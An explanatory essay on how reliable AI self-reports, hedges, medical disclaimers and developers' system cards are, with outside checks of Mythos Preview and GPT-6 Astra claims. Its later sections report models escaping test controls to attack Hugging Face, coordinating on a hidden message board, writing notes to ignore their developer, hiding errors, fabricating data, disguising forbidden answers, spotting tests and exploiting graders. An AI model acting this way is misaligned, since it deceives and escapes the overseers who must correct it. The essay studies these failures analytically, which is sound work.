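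Adapters can have a similar effect, because they are trained on the assumption that there is something to report. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained theirs on answers that began by agreeing that the model did something unusual. Across eight models, including one with nothing planted, 29% of the answers described a distinctive behaviour that didn't match the real one. For the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, the figure was 59%. Where that adapter failed completely, at least 99% of its answers were false reports of this kind, so many confessions from a model don't prove that any of them is true.

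Shenoy and colleagues' results show how much such errors weaken an admission as evidence. With their adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported doing this or something similar in 33% of answers. Models that did not deliberately underperform gave such reports in 15.8%. An admission was therefore about twice as likely from a model with the fault, so a single admission would raise a 20% suspicion that a model deliberately underperforms to only about 34%.

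Role-play and stories about dangerous AI can produce even more dramatic statements. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their misaligned models what goal they would pursue if no one controlled them, and some answered "World Domination". These models were harmful, but nothing in the tests showed them trying to take over the world. The question sets up a familiar science-fiction scene, which a model can complete without having such a plan. If a user asks a chatbot to play an evil AI, a safe model may produce the same speech as a dangerous one.

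Training on text about AI can also change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues trained models first on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the harmful advice alone, but gave harmful replies about as often.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a misaligned version made it misaligned too. Developers who collect a model's confessions should therefore keep them out of the training data for later models, whether or not the confessions are true.

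## What do people do when a system warns them about itself?

Even an accurate warning is useful only if it changes what people do in the right cases. Users overrely on a system when they follow a wrong answer despite a warning, and underrely on it when they abandon a correct answer because of a needless warning. A warning that makes people follow all answers less often reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so an experiment has to measure both.

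### Hedges on medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

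| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically significant difference, lowering people's agreement with the assistant and raising their accuracy. People with no assistant did best. Nearly all of them searched the web, while most people with an assistant did not. On questions the assistant got wrong, people who saw its plain answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who never saw them.

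Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one (a likelihood ratio of 1). The hedges still improved participants' accuracy, because people were trusting a poor assistant too much and more caution helped. With a better assistant, the same hedges could do harm. An exploratory analysis shows how often participants answered correctly with and without a hedge.

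| Wording | Assistant right, no hedge | Assistant right, hedge | Assistant wrong, no hedge | Assistant wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A general hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the assistant was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the assistant was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better assistant, random general hedges would lower their accuracy overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 74%. These figures are rough because the data are noisy, and people would probably react differently to an assistant that was usually right. But the four AI systems that took the nursing exam got 76% of their answers right, so random hedging by a system like that might well lower people's accuracy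 overall.

The table also suggests that the two wordings work differently. The general hedge mainly affected the answer it was attached to. The first-person hedge seems to have made people warier of the assistant as a whole, since those who saw it also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% among those who saw only plain answers). Participants' explanations fit this reading. Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the assistant's limitations, while those who saw general ones more often blamed the question or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less willing to use the assistant again, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave such hedges out.

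Kim and colleagues collected their data in September 2023. Later experiments show that other ways of expressing doubt can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on single words, on the relations stated in an answer and on the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they got better at detecting errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the answer seemed to have been checked already.

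Material that helps a user judge the answer may help more than a hedge. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced overreliance, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers.

### Warnings that track errors

Hedges placed at random show how people react to doubt, but a good warning should appear more often when the system is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings that were at least partly informative. In the study, 272 people judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000, based on a few facts such as age, education and working hours. A control group worked without help. The other four groups saw predictions from a simple statistical program that was right in 32 of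 the 40 cases, along with different amounts of information about the program's reliability.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No predictions | 78.0% |
| Predictions only | 79.0% |
| Predictions, and a statement that the program is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Predictions, each with the program's confidence | 82.5% |
| Predictions, each with the program's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

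Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, with between one and two more correct answers out of 40. Behzad and colleagues describe the last version as a program aware of its strengths and weaknesses. In practice, they trained a second program on the first one's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups with different error rates. This method needs no introspection, and it worked about as well as the program's own confidence.

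The researchers chose cases so that the confidence figure was appropriately low for half of the program's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. When it was low, participants' odds of following the wrong prediction were 39% lower than in the group that saw only predictions. When it was misleadingly high, the odds were nearly three times as great. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so showing confidence did not reliably reduce overreliance. Information about the program's weak spots improved scores mostly by about doubling participants' odds of following its correct predictions.

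*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of accurate and misleading confidence labels on AI advice. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. When the labels fitted the advice (high on right answers, low on wrong ones), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

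Fregosi and colleagues measured each error with a ratio that is above 1 if people made the error more often than they avoided it. For people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the ratio for following the advice was 0.14 when it had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. For people who started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, the ratio for rejecting the advice was 5.96 when it had low confidence and 0.53 when it had high confidence. Most people who saw correct advice with low confidence therefore kept their wrong answer, many of them because of the low confidence.

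Doubt hurt people's results here because they had little else to rely on. In a pilot study, participants solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so even advice that was right half the time was better than their own judgement. Kim's participants, by contrast, could search the web and got 74% right without the assistant. So whether a user should give up an answer because of a warning depends on what they would use instead.

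Users who can check an answer have an option besides accepting or abandoning it. In Kim's experiment, people who saw a first-person hedge reported searching the web 34% of the time, compared with 23% when the answer had no hedge. When users check, a needless warning wastes a few minutes but doesn't make them abandon a correct answer. On the nursing exam, a user who checked only the answers with low confidence ratings would have made few needless checks but missed most of the errors.

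Everyone in the puzzle study saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between good and bad labels may come from the puzzles themselves. Fregosi and colleagues discuss earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that people sometimes decide better when a system overstates its confidence, because they interpret probabilities poorly. That might justify some exaggeration in a system that is nearly always right, but the puzzle results show the danger of exaggeration in a less reliable one. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice, so relying on user ratings alone would push developers towards overconfident systems.

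### The same hedge from different systems

People also interpret a hedge based on how the system usually talks. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game and saw the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points.

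Both agents used the same moderate hedges, but one mixed them with very confident phrases and the other with very doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate hedges 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the doubtful one. "I'm pretty sure" sounds like a warning from a system that is normally certain, but like encouragement from one that rarely is. Users could therefore rely to different degrees on the same words from two systems, even if both systems are equally well calibrated and use those words for the same chance of error.

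People also relied on moderately hedged answers more often for mathematics questions (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at arithmetic. Opening with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by nearly 3 points, though it has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Reliance differed far more, by about 30%, between the people who thought the friendlier agent most competent and those who thought it least competent.

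Each of these experiments had only 50 participants, and hiding the answers probably exaggerated the hedges' effect. With the answers hidden, people relied on the doubtful agent's weakest phrases less than 10% of the time. Kim's participants could read the whole answers, and they agreed with more than 70% of the hedged ones. Some would have reached the same answer anyway, but a fluent explanation after a hedge may also undo much of the hedge's effect.

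### How often chatbots give medical disclaimers

In the experiments, researchers controlled when a warning appeared. In ordinary products, that depends on the developer's training and the user's question, and the frequency of medical disclaimers varies widely. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Across all years, only 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions had a disclaimer.

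Sharma and colleagues report that the share of model responses to medical images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for at least 26% of each type of image, and the simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. The decline for written questions is better supported.

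But Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot replace one, not advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They tested four models in July 2025 on 227 messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Today's chatbots may therefore seldom say that they aren't doctors while still advising nearly everyone with symptoms to see one.

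The definition of a disclaimer doesn't explain all of the variation, and a single percentage for all chatbots would mean little. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* also counted explicit disclaimers and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found them in 11.7% of answers about mammograms from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and in none from the November version. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

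### Constant disclaimers and specific warnings

A disclaimer on every answer can make users think harder, even though it doesn't show which answers are wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three approaches: constantly reminding users to verify the AI's answers, highlighting uncertain words, and hinting at the answer without stating it. The 400 participants answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong.

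All three methods could reduce overreliance, but mostly by making people rely on the AI less overall, even when it was right. Only the constant disclaimer made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the reasoning questions. People could reconsider their answers to those questions by working through them again, but they couldn't verify a count of beans from a photograph. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so they would have been less likely to notice the mistake later.

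Behzad's experiment compares general and specific information more directly. Telling people in every case that the program was right 80% of the time made them follow it more often overall, but they did not score significantly better than people working alone. Information about each prediction did improve scores significantly, even though it was misleading for half of the program's errors.

Many medical referrals fall between a constant disclaimer and a specific warning. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms. This helps a patient decide how soon to see a doctor, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's explanation of the symptoms is correct. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. But a patient with a minor complaint would then get only a mild warning, even if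 the answer was badly wrong.

### From experiments to daily use

Most of these results come from simulated or tightly controlled systems. The assistants in Kim's and Fregosi's studies gave prepared answers and were wrong half the time, far more often than most people would tolerate in a product. Behzad's participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which chatbot users seldom do, so they could work out how reliable the confidence figures were.

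The participants also had little at stake. Someone with a worrying symptom might take a hedge more seriously than a paid volunteer would, or might want reassurance too much to notice it. Zhou's results suggest that people adjust to how a system behaves within a single session, so people who repeatedly use a chatbot that hedges constantly may learn to ignore its hedges.

Records of real conversations could help settle this. They show what users write next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, mostly not what users believe or decide afterwards, which is the most important part. If a user thanks a chatbot for suggesting a dose and closes the window, the record doesn't show whether they called a pharmacist.

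## How accurate and complete have developers' reports been?

Researchers can't check a system card against known answers, as they can in an experiment on hedges, but during 2026 outsiders tested several of the largest claims that Anthropic and OpenAI had made about their models. Those tests show how accurate the claims were. Completeness is harder to judge, because readers can't see what a developer left out until another source reveals it.

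### Could Mythos Preview attack a network?

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They added that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it to produce an attack overnight and had a working one by morning.

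The system card made a narrower claim about whole networks. Outside testers had found that the model could attack a small company's poorly defended network from start to finish. Anthropic also reported failures in the same tests, including on a simulated industrial system.

Soon afterwards, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview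 would succeed against a well-defended target.

This closely matches the system card, including on the failure. It doesn't settle the broader claim about new flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Three successes in ten attempts is also a rough measurement, since a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce that result. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system, which the earlier version had failed to complete in April, in 3 of 10. Anthropic's card had described the outside results as a lower bound because the model was still improving when the testers' computing budget ran out, and the May results justified that caution.

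### Were the flaws real, and how serious were they?

Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe most of the flaws they had found, because more than 99% had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of their unpublished findings. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw described in the document is serious, or even that it exists.

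Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to being told, in effect, "trust us". He found it suspicious that the project had reported so many flaws and that almost none had a patch. But security researchers usually wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw, so outsiders can check such claims only after a delay.

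The later checks support Anthropic's claim that the flaws were real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be genuine.

The severity ratings held up much less well. Claude had rated the flaws itself, so these ratings are a kind of model self-report.

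| Date | Who checked Claude's ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's contractors, on 198 reports | They gave exactly the same rating in 89% of cases |
| May | Security firms and Anthropic, on 1,752 flaws rated high or critical | They confirmed 62.4% as high or critical |
| September | Maintainers of the affected software | They rated 51.3% as high or critical, where Claude had rated 91.5% that way |

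The September comparison comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. If the April figure had applied generally, reviewers in May should have confirmed about nine in ten of the high and critical ratings. One likely reason for the drop is that Anthropic had sent its most severe findings to experts first, and experts may agree more readily about those. The April figure was probably accurate for those 198 reports but unrepresentative of the rest.

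Even so, Anthropic's April estimate of "thousands" of serious flaws may well be right. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical severity, and 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900.

Garrity also doubts the claim that about nine in ten findings are genuine, because Anthropic's public ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is weak evidence, since withdrawing a finding takes much less time than fixing one. The 247 make up 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, which is about what we would expect if Anthropic's claim were true. But maintainers haven't resolved most of the entries, so the share could grow.

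His complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger. Anthropic's dashboard shows 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger, and the company's lists of public advisories don't match the ledger either. Anthropic had also put only about a tenth of its 26,153 findings into the ledger, so readers still have to take the company's word for most of the total.

### Was it far ahead of other models?

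Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it thought the model could do things that available models couldn't. Schneier says it is "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than others do. The evidence on whether it does varies with the task.

Mythos Preview's advantage in general hacking soon disappeared. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts; AISI's May report gives 3 of 10.

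Finding new flaws and turning them into attacks is a different skill. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses), cites a test called ExploitBench. Mythos Preview gained the fullest level of control on 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws in a browser component, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. This supports Anthropic, but the company helped fund or otherwise support ExploitBench's development. The security company XBOW also found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws from source code alone, though GPT-5.5 costs less and may suit most users better.

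Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still outperformed earlier models without those two flaws. This is good evidence that it was better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws, but weaker evidence that it could break into a fully protected browser.

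The most widely cited sceptical reply is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, whose company, AISLE, sells a rival system for finding flaws. Fort isolated the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight identified one flaw, but only one model fully worked out the other. Most of the models that spotted the first flaw also wrongly reported a problem in the repaired version of the code.

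Finding a flaw is much easier for a model that is given only the code containing it, and Fort doesn't claim that these models could have found the flaws unaided. He argues that a well-designed system can pick out that code, so the model matters less than Anthropic implied. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, AISLE later rediscovered the easier flaw this way but didn't claim to have done the same with the harder one. The essay also describes a test by another security company, Semgrep, which gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and a general instruction to look for flaws. None of them found either flaw.

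Results in the field also differ. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, recalls in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that Mythos found only one vulnerability in his project. According to Garrity, the model had reported five, of which three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. People had already examined curl unusually thoroughly, and attackers have many more ways into a browser. Both results can be accurate, but maintainers of other projects can't use either one to predict what the model would find in theirs.

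### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model meets this threshold if, suitably equipped, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without step-by-step human guidance. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

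In the August statement, OpenAI said it had not yet found that Astra had the ability, but considered the possibility serious enough to act on. Such statements are likely to become more common as models improve, because a test can rule out an ability only if the model fails it. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from one standard set of cybersecurity tasks, so those tasks were too easy to show how much more the model can do.

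The rule for deciding when to check a system also explains why a developer may act before it is sure. Suppose extra safeguards cost $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worth applying whenever the chance that it has the ability is above 2%. A developer who puts the chance at 5% should apply them, even though the model probably lacks the ability. If the developer does this for 20 such models, it should expect 19 false alarms, even though it made the right decision each time.

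Journalists and critics can therefore misread these designations. They may treat "cannot rule out" as a finding and overestimate what the model can do, or wrongly accuse the developer of raising a false alarm when the model turns out to lack the ability. But the wording also protects the developer, since almost no result would prove it false. To judge whether a company uses it responsibly, outsiders would need to know how often the suspected abilities turn out to be real, and the Astra case is only one example.

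The designation led to stronger safeguards but did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, by mistaking it for misuse. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical level, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model.

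### Checks on Astra

Outside tests support the claim that Astra was a large step up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests against current commercial software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium challenges, the rates were 30% and 15%.

These figures are better evidence of the change between two models than of whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, which doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often an attack must succeed. So a reader can accept Irregular's numbers and still reasonably disagree with OpenAI about the label.

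The evidence on how Astra tends to behave seems to conflict. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software the real target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

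Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes a broader simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but it searched for credentials such as passwords more often than Sol did.

Both findings can be right. A model may misbehave less in ordinary work but more in the rare cases where an attack would help it finish the job. "Better behaved than its predecessor" is then accurate on average, but a company planning to use Astra for security testing would want AISI's result.

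### Claims that outsiders can hardly check

Outsiders know much less about the claims on biological weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic had external groups, including government organisations, test whether Mythos Preview could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It took their results into account but drew the conclusions itself. It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible. It thought the risk from novel ones would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

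Changes to the thresholds make these conclusions hard to compare over time. Anthropic had reworded the CB-2 threshold by the time it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. The old wording required only that a model could help people make and use novel weapons, not that it could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could give real help without replacing a specialist, so "does not reach CB-2" may be less reassuring under the new wording.

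Anthropic also wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 did better on two of the chemical and biological tests, though Anthropic gave reasons for discounting those results. Skipping the report may have been sensible, but it left readers relying on an assessment of a different model.

The finding on AI research depends even more on the company's word. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach the company's threshold for automated AI research, which was then the ability to compress two years of progress into one. An outside test had found a significant improvement in the skills involved, although time limits had restricted the number of experiments the model could run. The deciding evidence was Anthropic's own daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially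 the senior ones.

Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model" and conceded that its basis was hard to show to others. Its models' abilities were also improving faster than before, which the company attributed to advances that its human researchers had made without much help from AI. An outsider would need access to the company's internal records to confirm that explanation. Anthropic's openness about its uncertainty is useful because it tells readers that this reassurance is weaker than earlier ones, but it doesn't give them a way to test the reassurance.

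### Incidents: who knew, and when?

A developer can also leave out an incident because it doesn't know about it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls of a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

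METR's independent investigation, published in August, found much that OpenAI had missed. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Better monitoring might have helped before 20 July, but a stricter duty to disclose would not have.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote notes in its own summaries telling itself to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the earnings data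 it was looking for, and made up the figures. Models also used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training tasks that were meant to be separate.

Fried and Sabin give dates for only some of these incidents. The table compares the delays in three cases.

| What happened | When | First public account | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
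| Early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and hid it | Before the model's announcement | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |

The file uploads stayed private for eight to eleven months. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be one of them. The fixed deadlines may therefore not cover the cases that matter most to outsiders.

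Anthropic described its own incidents in unusual detail in the Mythos Preview card. An early version escaped a sandbox after a tester told it to try, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another obtained an answer by a forbidden method and reasoned that its final submission shouldn't look too accurate. Anthropic estimates that such cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and it found no clear cases in the final version. It also admits that it was at first unaware of how much risk the early versions posed.

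Independent testers also have difficulty keeping agents contained. AISI published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its own cybersecurity exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

A developer with weak monitoring finds fewer incidents, so it can honestly report fewer. If a company suddenly discloses six incidents, its models may be behaving worse, or it may have started monitoring them more closely.

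### When a model recognises a test

Even a developer that reports every test result may give a misleading picture if its model behaves differently in tests than in real use. This can happen when the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, AISI found that the model could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy when asked, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

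Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations when it thinks they are real but in only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure misbehaviour in 2.8% of cases. The rate in real use will be 10%, if the model doesn't mistake real work for a test. The developer could honestly report 2.8% and still understate the problem more than threefold.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. To check whether Opus 4.8 behaves differently, Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside it that represent awareness of being tested. The model then became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, and more prone to deception and to leaving out important information. This suggests that ordinary tests make it look somewhat better than it is. But suppressing an unrelated pattern, as a comparison, also made the model talk about being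 tested less often, so some of the changes may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness.

Developers also can't rely on models to mention what they have noticed. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A preliminary look at its internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled. Most of that awareness may be harmless. Anthropic classed only about 0.5% of episodes as attempts to exploit the grader, but that is still several times the 0.1% found in the written reasoning.

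### Models that grade their relatives

Developers run too many tests for people to read all the results, so they use models as graders. For the audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran about 2,600 sessions in which one model probed Opus 4.8 and another scored its behaviour. The company used Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards for these roles. It also used Opus 4.7 to summarise training records so that staff could look for worrying behaviour. Mythos Preview therefore helped produce the evidence in the card. This differs from Claude's role in a section of Anthropic's risk report, where it reviews the finished assessment.

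Models from the same family may share blind spots. Suppose a grader misses 30% of a certain kind of deception. If another grader also misses 30%, but its errors are independent of the first's, the two together miss only 9%. If similar training has taught both graders the same habits, they may miss exactly the same cases, and the pair would still miss 30% even though their agreement would make the result look more reliable.

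In April, Anthropic had a second copy of Mythos Preview review each software bug report and discard those that weren't real or important. If the company kept that step for the larger scan it reported in May, more than a third of the severe ratings passed the model's review but did not convince human experts. These ratings erred toward overstating the danger, which may be because the two copies share the same habits.

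AISI and another outside tester, Andon Labs, ran automated audits of Opus 4.8 that were similar to Anthropic's but covered fewer scenarios. These audits guard against mistakes in how Anthropic ran its own, but they offer less protection against a flaw in the general approach, since a model that recognises one automated audit may recognise the others.

### Mistakes in the documents themselves

Some errors are simpler. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the model, because the words had come from Opus 4.6. It also corrected its summary of findings by an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. In the cybersecurity section, it explained that some scores differed from earlier ones because its grading had marked successful answers as failures. OpenAI (2026) likewise revised its Astra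 card after release, and on 22 September added results from updated versions of some alignment tests.

Outsiders catch mistakes as well. A reader of the Mythos Preview card noticed that a chart labelled "dishonesty rate" gave the model, Anthropic's best-aligned, the highest score of any shown, at 80%. The title and the surrounding text suggested that the chart actually showed honesty. A second chart, on how often models invent facts, seemed to have the same fault. The corrections that Anthropic listed the next day mention neither chart.

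The reader then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the document and asked whether any charts had problems, and the model named the honesty chart first. A model from the same family can evidently proofread well. Anyone can spot a label that contradicts the text beside it by comparing the two, but a grader that shares the tested model's blind spots has no such contradiction on the page to alert it to what it missed.

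## Are developers' warnings costly admissions or advertising?

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of selling through fear. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on people's heads, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million.

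Outside tests confirmed most of what Anthropic had claimed about the model's hacking, but that doesn't refute Altman, because an accurate warning can still be advertising. The motive behind a warning matters most when outsiders can't test it, as with a model that only the company's staff have used. Readers then have little to judge the warning by except what they know about the speaker.

### The case that fear sells

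Developers' warnings may work as advertising because a dangerous model is presumably also a powerful one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies this argument to system cards, noting that companies publish them voluntarily but present them like the side effects in a drug commercial. It suggests that frightening stories are the best advertising a company could have.

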